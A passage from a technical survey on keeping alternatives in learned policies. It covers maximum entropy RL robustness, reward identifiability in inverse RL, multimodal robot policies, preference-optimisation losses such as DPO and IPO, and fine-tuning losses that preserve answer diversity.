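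The set also excludes some ordinary disturbances. If a new wall makes a previously possible move impossible, p̃ is zero where p is positive, so the divergence is infinite. In a worked example with normally distributed noise, the divergence is also infinite if the adversary shifts the next state without making it noisier. Eysenbach and Levine leave open whether the guarantee extends to the sets used in other work on robust control, such as all dynamics within a given KL divergence of the original.

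### Tests with simulated robots

In one experiment, a simulated arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the worst place to move the hole. With small shifts, policies trained with and without the entropy bonus both succeeded almost every time. With shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the policy trained with the bonus succeeded. Neither worked with larger shifts.

In another experiment, Eysenbach and Levine trained an arm to push a puck to a target, then added a barrier. The standard policy always took the same route and almost always hit the barrier, while the maximum entropy policy took many routes, some of which still worked. When the researchers instead moved the puck partway through a run, only the policy trained with the largest entropy weight could handle large displacements.

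Adding random noise to a standard policy did not have the same effect. In a navigation task with penalised areas near the start, the maximum entropy policy avoided them precisely and varied its route only after passing them. A standard policy with added noise could get around a new obstacle, but it also strayed into the penalised areas.

Varied behaviour can improve the worst-case success rate without raising the average. Suppose a barrier is equally likely to block either of two routes. A policy that always goes left succeeds in half of the environments, while a policy that picks a route at random on each attempt succeeds half of the time in every environment. Both average 50 per cent, but the worst case is 0 for the first policy and 50 per cent for the second. Retrying also helps the random policy, which succeeds at least once in three attempts 87.5 per cent of the time.

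Eysenbach and Levine also tried to make a policy robust to a given list of reward functions, a problem similar to planning for the worst cases of a posterior. They generated ten problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions, and searched for a single reward whose maximum entropy policy would do well under all five. The resulting policies' worst-case reward averaged 0.91 of the best achievable, compared with 0.56 for choosing the action with the highest minimum reward and 0.60 for choosing at random.

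### When the bonus favours the wrong action

The entropy bonus can harm performance when success depends on precise actions. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a two-step example in which each action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, where any second action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 point and all others lose 20. A positive first action leads to a bad state, where every second action loses 1 point.

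The best policy starts with a negative action and then acts precisely, for a reward of 1. But with α = 1, the entropy bonus reverses the ranking. Ignoring the slight discount, the value of each state, including the bonus, is:

- good state: 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61
- bad state: −1 + ln 2 = −0.31

The numbers inside the logarithms are the widths of the usable action ranges. The bad state scores higher because the policy can act completely at random there without making things worse. The maximum entropy policy therefore chooses the bad state about 58 per cent of the time. The good state scores higher if α is below 0.87.

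This remains after training has converged, so neither poor exploration nor a shortage of data explains it. Zhang and colleagues prove that in any problem with continuous actions, extra states of this kind can make the maximum entropy policy arbitrarily bad at a chosen state without changing the truly optimal policy. Adding such states everywhere can turn the maximum entropy solution into the worst policy of the original problem.

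They then compared two widely used algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC), which includes the entropy bonus in its objective, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the baseline without it. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor with realistic dynamics and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better on three other tasks, including one where the agent had to get round a wall and PPO converged to a poor local solution.

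SAC and PPO differ in other ways too, so comparing SAC with a modified version of itself is more informative. Zhang and colleagues made SAC ignore the entropy bonus wherever it substantially changed the ranking of actions, which corrected most of the mistakes on the vehicle and quadrotor tasks. This version is hard to use in large problems because it needs reliable value estimates across the whole action space, but the result supports the case for varying the entropy weight by state, as weighted maximum entropy IRL does.

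### What a random demonstrator reveals

When conditions change, a learner can also use its inferred reward to plan a new policy, but the reward must be correct beyond the original conditions. Randomness in the demonstrator's choices helps the learner infer such a reward. Under the noisy-choice formula, the learner can work out how much better one route is than another from how often a driver chooses each. If the driver always took the best route, the learner could tell only which route was best.

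However, that value combines the immediate reward with everything that follows. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly what remains unknown. They assume an expert who maximises reward plus λ times entropy, and a learner who knows λ, the discount factor γ, the dynamics and the expert's exact policy π. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, there is exactly one reward that produces this policy and has v as its value function:

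R(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown entries, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The remaining n unknowns are the values v(s), which are the same ambiguity as the hidden additions Φ described earlier.

Suppose a driver chooses each day between a free road and a toll road. Compared with the free road, the toll road adds r to today's reward and x to tomorrow's, perhaps because it comes with a voucher. With λ = 1,

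ln [π(toll road)/π(free road)] = r + γx.

If γ is 0.95 and the driver takes the toll road on 71 per cent of days, the right-hand side is 0.9. The driver may dislike the toll and value the voucher (r = −1, x = 2) or like the toll road (r = 0.9, x = 0). Both explanations fit perfectly, but if the vouchers end, use of the toll road would fall to 27 per cent of days under the first and stay at 71 per cent under the second.

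Data from a second driver with the same tastes but a discount factor of 0.25 can determine r and x. If this driver takes the toll road on 38 per cent of days, then r + 0.25x = −0.5. The two equations have only one solution, r = −1 and x = 2.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result that observing two experts with the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics identifies the reward up to a constant, provided the two settings differ enough in ways that affect choices. For example, if every action in a state leads to the same next state, the future cancels out of every comparison between those actions, so changing the discount factor gives no information about future rewards. In a standard class of problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, any two different discount factors are enough.

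One test used a random problem with ten states and five actions, and started the search for a reward from six different points. With one expert, the fitted rewards reproduced the expert's policy almost exactly but were wrong. With a second expert, whose discount factor was 0.25 instead of 0.95, every search recovered the true reward up to a constant and a small numerical error.

The test used exact policies, whereas a real learner has to estimate them. If the two settings are nearly the same, a small error in the estimated choice frequencies can cause a large error in the inferred reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives error bounds for finite data, but only for one selected reward among those that fit a single expert, so it does not remove the ambiguity.

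### Rewards that transfer to new conditions

A reward can fit the expert's behaviour perfectly and still be useless in other environments. For example, setting v to zero in the formula gives the reward λ ln π(a|s), which encodes only the expert's action frequencies. An agent that maximises this reward plus λ times entropy will reproduce those frequencies in any environment, even if the actions lead to different states there.

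One remedy is to learn a reward that depends only on the state. Fu, Luo and Levine tested this in their 2018 paper on adversarial IRL. They learned a reward in one simulated environment and used it to train a new policy in a changed one, such as a maze with a wall moved or a four-legged robot with two legs disabled. State-only rewards transferred much better than rewards that also depended on the action.

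Cao and colleagues found that the paper's theoretical conditions for recovering such a reward were imprecise and, on some readings, insufficient. In their corrected version, two states are linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same starting state. If the dynamics are deterministic, the learner can recover a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if chains of these links connect all the states.

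A game that alternates between two boards fails this test. Adding c points to every position on the first board and subtracting c/γ from every position on the second changes no decision, because the player cannot avoid the alternation. If a new version lets the player stay on one board, these changes can affect the player's decisions.

The assumption that reward depends only on the state also has to be true of the demonstrator. It is false for a driver who dislikes turning left, because that driver's reward depends on actions. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward fits a policy only if a certain set of linear equations has a solution, so a learner can sometimes detect that the assumption is false.

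### Two ways round an obstacle

In robotics, the usual argument for keeping alternatives applies even when rewards, dynamics and tasks stay the same. A network trained by regression averages the routes it was shown, so if half the demonstrations pass an obstacle one metre to the left and half pass one metre to the right, the robot drives into the obstacle. A policy with a separate peak, or mode, for each side avoids this. Diffusion and flow policies can represent several modes because they turn random noise into an action over several steps.

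Many researchers attribute the success of such policies to this ability. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, tested this explanation on 28 robot-learning benchmarks. Unlike earlier comparisons, theirs used the same network designs for flow and regression policies. The flow policies outperformed regression by more than 5 per cent on only a handful of tasks, and these were tasks that needed high precision, such as insertion, rather than those with the most obvious alternatives.

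Further tests also counted against the explanation. Pan and colleagues sampled many actions from flow policies in ambiguous situations, such as a robot facing a T-shaped block that it could push from either side, and the samples formed a single cluster. They also replaced each sampled action with the mean of 64 samples, which should sharply reduce success if the policy has separate modes. Success rates fell by only two to four percentage points on three tasks.

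The third test replaced the human demonstrations with runs of a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same situation. The flow policy succeeded in 72 per cent of trials and regression in 64 per cent, compared with 78 and 58 per cent with the human demonstrations. The gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 8, so varied demonstrations may explain part of the flow policy's advantage, although the new data also differed in other ways.

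Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage of flow policies over regression mainly to refining an action in steps, with a training target at every step and some noise added during training. Their two-step policy, which has no randomness when in use, performed about as well as the flow policies. On one set of ten long tasks, it succeeded 82.2 per cent of the time, compared with 81.6 per cent for flow and 78.0 per cent for regression. They found that both multi-step methods produced more plausible actions in unfamiliar states, but could not explain why.

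These results are consistent with the obstacle argument. When Pan and colleagues gave the models data with two clearly different actions in the same state, regression produced an action between the two, while the flow policy learned both. The benchmarks rarely contain such data, because each observation has so many dimensions that two demonstrations almost never contain the same one. A regression policy can therefore go left in one situation and right in a slightly different one. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, also found few truly ambiguous situations in standard simulated benchmarks, where regression remained competitive.

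### Policies that lose the alternatives anyway

A model that can represent several modes may still not learn them. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) tests a standard diffusion policy on seven tasks with balanced demonstrations. In the block-pushing task, 97.6 per cent of the trained policy's runs used the same strategy. In two tasks with four demonstrated strategies, one strategy never appeared. On two tasks with a real humanoid robot, where either arm would work, every run used the same arm.

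One cause, identified by Datres and colleagues, is that these policies turn noise into actions with a continuous function, so some noise values must produce actions between the modes. Suppose the noise has a standard normal distribution, the two modes are two metres apart, and the output changes by at most ten metres per unit of noise. The noise must then change by at least 0.2 for the output to move from one mode to the other. If this interval lies in the middle of the distribution, about 8 per cent of actions fall between the modes, where the obstacle is. A steeper function reduces this share, but neural networks tend to learn smooth ones. Keeping both modes can therefore put some probability on unwanted actions that no one demonstrated.

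*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) instead points to the small size of robot datasets. A diffusion model can come close to memorising them, so it often learns only one action for each observation. This may not reduce the success rate on the original task, where one good action is enough, but it matters if a later procedure samples many actions and picks the best, because the samples will be nearly identical.

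Alternatives are useful at some moments in a task and cause errors at others, so the policy in *MARS Policy* (2026) produces varied actions in phases where several paths are valid and acts deterministically elsewhere. The maximum entropy policy in the navigation task showed the same pattern.

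## Preference labels treated as certain

A robot demonstration shows only what someone did, while preference data also include an alternative that someone rejected. Developers of language models collect many pairs of answers to the same prompt, have a person pick the better answer in each pair, and train a model to favour the preferred answers. How much probability the rejected answers keep depends on the training loss, and one widely used loss reaches its optimum when that probability is zero.

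### From pairs to a policy

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

This is the noisy-choice model with two options and β = 1. A score gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1.4 means 80 per cent prefer A, and a gap of 4.6 means 99 per cent do.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the model in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model's scores r to the recorded choices. They then train the policy π on those scores, with a KL penalty of strength τ towards a reference policy π_ref. As before, the best policy is π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ)/Z.

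Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the reward model. Its loss follows in three steps:

1. Solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = τ ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt.
2. Subtract the rewards of two answers. The constant cancels, so r(A) − r(B) = τh, where h = ln[π(A)/π(B)] − ln[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)].
3. Put this gap into the Bradley-Terry model and take the log-loss. If the label favours A, the loss is −ln σ(τh).

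The quantity h measures how far training has moved the odds between the two answers. At h = 1, the odds in favour of A are 2.7 times as high as under the reference policy.

### Why unanimous labels demand a zero

Suppose that a share p of the labels on a pair favour A. The average loss is

−p ln σ(τh) − (1 − p) ln σ(−τh),

which is smallest when σ(τh) = p, or h = ln[p/(1 − p)]/τ. If 80 per cent of labels favour A, the two answers are the only ones and the reference policy treats them equally, then B keeps 20 per cent of the probability at τ = 1 and 5.9 per cent at τ = 0.5. A larger τ keeps the policy closer to the reference, as intended.

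If every label favours A, the second term disappears and the loss keeps falling as h grows. Raising τh from 4.6 to 6.9 still reduces it from 0.010 to 0.001. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the penalty then fails to keep the optimal probability of the rejected answer above zero, whatever the value of τ. The Bradley-Terry model can reproduce a probability of 1 only with an infinite reward gap, and dividing that gap by any finite τ leaves it infinite.

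The labels for a pair of answers can all agree by chance even when people's preferences are divided. If 80 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, three independent labels all favour A 51 per cent of the time (0.8³), and the optimal policy then gives zero probability to B, which one person in five prefers. With only one label per pair, the optimal policy always rules out one of the answers, and one time in five it rules out the more popular one. Azar and colleagues note that such all-or-nothing preferences are common in collected datasets.

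A test of the prediction used three answers, with one label for each pair and a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO always chose the top answer for every τ tested. The example is far simpler than a language model, but it isolates the effect of the loss.

The softmax keeps the rejected answer's probability above zero, but how far above depends on when training stops. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li) therefore analyses a finite number of training steps instead of the final optimum. Stopping early can protect the alternatives, but then the number of steps controls how much probability they keep, which τ was supposed to control.

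### What a reward model adds

Ordinary RLHF has the same optimum as DPO in theory, but Azar and colleagues expect it to be less affected. In practice, a reward model trained on unanimous labels underfits them, so its score gaps stay finite. If the gap stops at 3 points, the rejected answer keeps 4.7 per cent of the probability at τ = 1, and the developer can raise that share by raising τ. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, also states that DPO loses this regularisation.

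However, this protection is a by-product of imperfect fitting, and nobody has chosen how strong it is. A DPO policy may underfit for similar reasons, because it is also a neural network that has to fit many prompts at once. If two similar pairs have opposite labels, a network that treats them alike is in effect fitting a preference probability strictly between 0 and 1. The argument that probability falls to zero applies in full only to a model flexible enough to fit each pair separately.

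A policy can also learn from a reward model without reinforcement learning. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a method that trains an explicit reward model, then uses squared error to fit the policy so that its implied reward differences match the reward model's. If the reward model gives a finite difference, the policy is therefore fitted to a finite difference too. A more cautious version allows for uncertainty about which reward model is right.

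### Losses with a finite optimum

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the use of log-odds. On that scale, raising a preference from 99 to 99.9 per cent counts for more than raising it from 50 to 90 per cent. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability itself that people prefer the policy's answer to one sampled from the data, minus τ times the KL penalty. That probability cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect.

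For a labelled pair, the IPO loss is

(h − 1/(2τ))².

The optimal gap for a pair with unanimous labels is 1/(2τ), and the loss rises if training widens the gap further. If only a share p of the labels favour A, the optimal gap shrinks to (2p − 1)/(2τ). In the three-answer example, the lowest-ranked answer keeps 23 per cent of the probability at τ = 1.

Label smoothing keeps the DPO loss but assumes that a fraction ε of labels are wrong:

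−(1 − ε) ln σ(τh) − ε ln σ(−τh).

The optimum is now σ(τh) = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the optimal τh is ln 9 ≈ 2.2, so the optimal h is about 2.2/τ.

The table shows how much probability the rejected answer keeps at the optimum when there are only two answers, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and every label favours the same one. The last two methods are described below.

| Method | Where training stops | Rejected answer at τ = 0.5 | Rejected answer at τ = 0.1 |
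|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Never | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | h = 1/(2τ) | 27% | 0.7% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | h = 2.2/τ | 1.2% | 0.00000003% |
| Noise-corrected DPO, ε = 0.1 | Never | 0 | 0 |
| Chi-squared preference optimisation, rewards from 0 to 1 | Score gap of 2 | 8.7% | 0.0000015% |

The penalty's strength at a given τ can differ between rows because IPO weighs the penalty against a probability, while DPO weighs it against log-odds, which can be much larger. Label smoothing would also leave the rejected answer 27 per cent at τ = 2.2. With both IPO and label smoothing, a developer can choose the rejected answer's share by setting τ. But at τ = 0.1, label smoothing raises that share from exactly zero to only a negligible amount.

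**Noise-corrected DPO** uses the same assumption about wrong labels for a different purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss as

[(1 − ε) L(A, B) − ε L(B, A)] / (1 − 2ε),

where L(A, B) is the DPO loss when the label favours A. Averaged over random label flips, this equals the loss on the correct labels. At ε = 0 it reduces to DPO, and at ε = 0.5 the labels contain no information and the denominator is zero.

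The correction strengthens preferences. If 80 per cent of labels favour A and 10 per cent of labels are flipped, then 87.5 per cent would favour A without the flips, because 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8. Label smoothing moves the target the other way, to 74 per cent. With a single label, the corrected loss falls without limit as h grows, so it pushes the probability of the rejected answer towards zero more strongly than DPO does. The method removes a bias that would otherwise persist even in a large dataset, but it does not stop the rejected answer's probability from approaching zero in any one pair.

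The right ε is also uncertain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates most real annotation noise at 5 to 20 per cent, while *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise rates of 20 to 40 per cent.

**Chi-squared preference optimisation** limits how far any answer's probability can rise above its probability under the reference policy. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the inferred reward. They replace ln z in the DPO loss with z + ln z, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y). This corresponds to adding a chi-squared divergence penalty, which grows much faster than the KL penalty as z increases.

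Suppose that τ = 0.1 and that an answer with a reference probability of 1 per cent earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. With the KL penalty alone, the best policy gives that answer a probability of 99.5 per cent. With both penalties, it gives about 9 per cent. If the high reward is a mistake, adding the second penalty greatly reduces the damage, but if the reward is correct, the policy loses most of the benefit.

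The chi-squared penalty alone can set an answer's probability to exactly zero, so Huang and colleagues keep the KL penalty as well, which prevents this for any finite reward. If the labels were unanimous, minimising the loss would still require an infinite score gap between the two answers. The method therefore also clips the gap at twice the largest possible reward. Beyond that point the loss is flat, so training stops widening the gap.

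Huang and colleagues prove that, with enough labelled pairs, their method performs nearly as well as any policy whose typical answers are well covered by the data. The number of pairs required depends on how well the data cover that one policy, whereas the number for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy DPO could learn. The guarantee assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct, and the number of pairs required grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

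### Answers that nobody compared

DPO and IPO control only the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves either loss unchanged. Suppose a policy gives the preferred answer 30 per cent, the rejected one 10 per cent and all other answers 60 per cent. A policy that gives them 3, 1 and 96 per cent has the same loss. Training meant to promote the preferred answer can therefore make it less likely, while probability moves to answers that nobody has judged.

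Azar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that if the data compare only two of three possible answers, the IPO loss has infinitely many optimal policies, one for each probability of the third answer. Their uniqueness proof requires the compared answers to cover everything the reference policy can produce, which no dataset of long texts could do. The network and the training procedure then determine which optimum a language model reaches. Two answers to one prompt often share many words, so an update that lowers the probability of one can also lower the probability of the other.

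Jiang and colleagues address the problem by adding a log-loss on the examples that trained the reference policy, which directly penalises a fall in their probability. Huang and colleagues prove that a similar combination, DPO plus a log-loss on the reference policy's answers, does not prevent over-optimisation in general. Calandriello and colleagues instead draw new pairs from the current policy during training and label them with a trained preference model. An answer that gains probability therefore soon appears in a comparison, but the result depends on how the preference model judges unfamiliar answers.

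The choice of pairs also affects which answer IPO favours. Suppose that 51 per cent of people prefer A to B, 51 per cent prefer A to C, and 99 per cent prefer B to C. A wins both of its comparisons, but if all three answers are sampled equally often, IPO gives the most probability to B because of its large margin over C. If C makes up only 1 per cent of the samples and A and B share the rest equally, A gets the most. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no fixed sampling distribution guarantees that IPO will give the most probability to an answer that beats every other. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, however, IPO ranks the answers correctly however they are sampled.

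Repeated training can undo IPO's protection. If labellers unanimously prefer one of two answers, τ = 0.5, and each trained policy becomes the reference for the next round, then each round adds 1 to the preferred answer's log-odds. The rejected answer's probability falls from 50 per cent to 27 per cent after one round, 0.7 per cent after five and 0.005 per cent after ten. Chen and colleagues prove that such loops can make the policy collapse onto a few answers, or oscillate when preferences are circular, and they identify settings that keep it stable. They find similar behaviour in DPO.

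### How much the choice of loss matters in practice

The differences between these losses are much smaller in tests on language models than at their theoretical optima. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) compares models trained on the same human labels with three losses, measuring how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's answer above the original model's. Averaged over three datasets, the rates for a 13-billion-parameter model were 58.4 per cent with DPO, 58.3 with IPO and 56.3 with noise-corrected DPO. For a 14-billion-parameter model from another family, they were 73.7, 74.6 and 73.5. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small do not establish a ranking.

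Using information about each label's reliability made a larger difference. Afzali and colleagues trained a small language model on 30 per cent of the human labels, used it to label the remaining pairs, and weighted each pair by the small model's confidence. This raised the averages to between 60.3 and 62.7 per cent for the first large model and between 75.6 and 77.3 per cent for the second. Under DPO, a positive weight does not change the optimum for an isolated pair, because the loss still keeps falling as the model favours the preferred response more strongly. But a lower weight gives doubtful pairs less influence before training stops and when they conflict with other pairs.

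In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) found that label smoothing did worse than plain DPO. They trained three models for one pass through a preference dataset and compared their answers on seven sets of prompts, mostly with a reward model as judge. The smoothed version won fewer than half of its comparisons with plain DPO in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and prompt set. This may be because smoothing weakens the training signal from the start, by 20 per cent when ε = 0.1, so a model learns less in a single pass. The original models lost to DPO by a wide margin in the same tests, which suggests that learning too little hurt performance there.

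Cho and colleagues' method, PLC-DPO, assesses each label by comparing the policy's current score gap on that pair with the recent average. It treats the label as probably correct if the gap is well above average, probably flipped if it is well below, and probably a tie if it is near the average. The loss then mixes ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a term that pushes the gap towards zero. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test set, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5 per cent of comparisons with DPO, 5 percentage points more than the next-best method.

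The advantage was clearest with bad labels. When Cho and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of the training labels, a small model trained with PLC-DPO still beat a DPO model trained on the original labels in 62 per cent of comparisons, although this test had only 80 prompts. PLC-DPO uses the policy's own preferences as evidence about the labels, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. The researchers reduce this risk by starting with ordinary DPO.

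*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a preliminary policy, then uses its errors on held-out labels to decide which outcomes are plausible for each new pair. If only "A is better" is plausible, the optimal preference probability is 1 − ε, as with label smoothing. If both outcomes are plausible, the optimum is a tie. In a test with rankings of six answers, the method predicted 66.6 per cent of pairwise preferences correctly, against 66.5 per cent for DPO. Liu and colleagues also prove that the method's conservative design can leave a bias that more unlabelled training data would not remove.

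Most of these tests measure average answer quality, and none of the reported scores measures how much probability the policy still gives to the rejected answers. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a policy could recover if a label turned out to be wrong.

### Disagreement that is not error

Azar and colleagues define the preference probability as the share of people who would choose A over B, so 0.8 may mean that one person in five really prefers B. Smoothing and noise correction treat that minority label as a mistake. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that persistent disagreement between expert annotators often reflects real ambiguity, and that models should train on the full distribution of labels (a soft label) instead of the most common one. If four of five people prefer A, the target would be 0.8 and DPO's optimal gap would be finite.

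Soft labels help only if there are enough votes to estimate them. If there are three votes and all are for A, the target is still 1. Adding one vote to each side, as in the smoothing of the toll driver's routes, gives a target of 2/3 after one vote for A, 4/5 after three and 11/12 after ten. This is label smoothing with an error rate that shrinks as the evidence grows, whereas a fixed ε gives the same target after one vote as after ten unanimous votes.

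Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, studied sparse votes using an image dataset with many annotators per picture. With only a few votes per picture, training on individual votes as separate labels worked better than training on the observed proportions. With the full set of votes, both worked equally well. Whether this holds for preferences between texts is an open question.

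Some datasets also record how strongly each person preferred an answer. In HelpSteer3, annotators rate this strength from 1 to 3. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a test of whether stronger ratings from annotators who all preferred the same answer predicted that one held-out annotator would prefer it too. The results support using strength as a signal, but they do not show that a rating of 3 corresponds to any particular probability. Cho and colleagues found a similar but weak signal in a dataset with several human judgements per pair. Their method's average weight on "tie" was 0.081 for unanimous pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most people called a tie.

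Even an accurate share of votes can hide why people disagree. Suppose half of readers give answer A 10 points and the other half give it 0, while everyone gives B 5 points and C 8. A then wins half of its comparisons with B and half with C, but everyone prefers C to B. No single score for A fits these results, because it would have to equal the scores of both B and C, which differ. Distributional preference learning instead gives each answer a distribution of scores, and a distribution for A with half its weight at 10 and half at 0 fits all three comparisons. The comparison with B alone would not have revealed the split, since votes would also divide evenly between two answers that everyone considers equally good.

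## Fine-tuning on one demonstrated answer per prompt

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually trains a language model on one written answer per prompt, whereas a preference label involves two answers. Cross-entropy loss measures only how probable the model makes the demonstrated answer. A maths problem can have thousands of correct solutions, but the loss treats all except the demonstrated one like mistakes.

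Suppose a model answers a problem correctly by algebra with probability 0.45, correctly by geometry with probability 0.45, and wrongly with probability 0.10. The demonstration uses algebra. A gradient step raises the score of the demonstrated answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, and lowers the score of every other answer in proportion to its own probability. After one full step, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08. The geometric solution has lost 20 percentage points, while the wrong answer has lost only 2. Enough further steps would bring both close to zero.

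Some researchers object that training takes probability away from good alternatives, and they design losses that keep the model's answers varied. Others object that cross-entropy does not control how the remaining probability is divided between right and wrong answers, so they want less of it left over. In the example, the odds of geometry against the wrong answer fell from 4.5:1 to about 3.2:1.

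### How much variety the loss removes

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the loss of variety in six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with one answer each, and sampled several responses to every test prompt. They used Self-BLEU to measure how much the wording of the responses overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 100, and had a language model score quality from 0 to 5. On a set of short instructions, fine-tuning with cross-entropy raised the average overlap from 16 to 44. It also raised average quality from 3.6 to 4.1, so some of the lost variety consisted of bad answers.

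Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the narrowing to the model neglecting patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning data and forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining. Different losses address the two causes.

GEM, short for game-theoretic entropy maximisation, is a 2024 method by Li and colleagues that mainly reduces forgetting. Let q be the target distribution, which puts all its weight on the demonstrated token, and let p be the model's distribution. The loss is

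−E_q[ln p] + E_{p_T}[ln p], where p_T(y) ∝ p(y)^(1/T).

The temperature T lies between 0 and 1, so p_T is a sharpened copy of p. Training treats p_T as fixed when computing the gradient. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that this gradient equals the gradient of −T E_q[ln p_T], which is T times the ordinary cross-entropy on the sharpened copy.

Because GEM's sharpened copy of the model is more confident than the model itself, GEM's updates toward the demonstrated token shrink earlier than cross-entropy's. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the demonstration contains the most probable one, cross-entropy raises that token's score in proportion to 0.20. With T = 0.5, the sharpened probabilities are 0.96, 0.03 and 0.004, so GEM raises the score in proportion to only 0.04.

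GEM slows the loss of probability on alternatives but does not guarantee them a minimum. If a context always has the same demonstrated token, the optimum still gives that token all the probability. As with DPO on unanimous labels, the alternatives keep some probability because training stops early. When the data for a context are split 90 to 10 between two tokens, cross-entropy is lowest at 90 to 10, while the GEM loss with T = 0.5 is lowest at 75 to 25. The extra variety may help later training, but it makes the model less accurate at predicting what the demonstrators do.

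Focal loss, which comes from image recognition, addresses the neglect of rare patterns. It multiplies −ln p by (1 − p)^γ, which changes the weight of each token's gradient to

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p.

With γ = 2, a demonstrated token has a weight of 0.03 if the model gives it a probability of 0.9. The weight rises to 0.60 at a probability of 0.5 and 1.22 at 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on tokens that the model does not yet predict well.

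Klypa and Cherednichenko combine the two ideas in the tempered focal loss, TOFU:

−g(p) T ln p_T(demonstrated token).

The weight g is computed from the original probability because the sharpened probability would be even smaller for difficult tokens, and using it could give those tokens too much influence. The table shows averages over the six models.

| Training | Overlap, short instructions | Quality, short instructions | Overlap, stories | Quality, stories |
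|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 16.1 | 3.6 | 13.9 | 3.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 43.6 | 4.1 | 23.4 | 4.6 |
| Focal loss | 27.8 | 4.0 | 15.7 | 4.5 |
| GEM | 25.9 | 4.0 | 13.2 | 4.4 |
| TOFU | 20.9 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 4.4 |
| λ-PR | 3.3 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 2.8 |

TOFU keeps most of the gain in quality while removing much of the increase in overlap. λ-PR, an earlier loss that excludes tokens the model already predicts well, has by far the lowest overlap, but its answers are worse than those of the untrained models. Low overlap can therefore reflect noise instead of useful variety. TOFU also produces the most distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a benchmark that compares meaning instead of wording.

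Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned three specialised models on 100,000 maths problems with worked solutions. They measured the average success rate of single answers and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Averaged over the three models and three benchmarks, cross-entropy gave a success rate of 38.1 per cent and a pass@k of 62.8 per cent. TOFU lowered the success rate to 35.6 per cent but raised pass@k to 66.5 per cent, while GEM raised the success rate to 39.7 per cent but lowered pass@k to 61.9 per cent. A loss that increases variety in stories therefore does not necessarily help a model find more correct solutions.

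More varied answers might also include more harmful ones. Klypa and Cherednichenko tested this by counting how often models failed to refuse the harmful requests in Malicious Instruct. TOFU did not raise this rate for Qwen-3 or Phi-4, which already had safety training. The other models failed to refuse so often after any kind of fine-tuning that the test could hardly have detected further harm, so the evidence that TOFU does not increase harm comes from two models. On multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge, TOFU scored about the same as cross-entropy.

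### Adding variety only at some tokens

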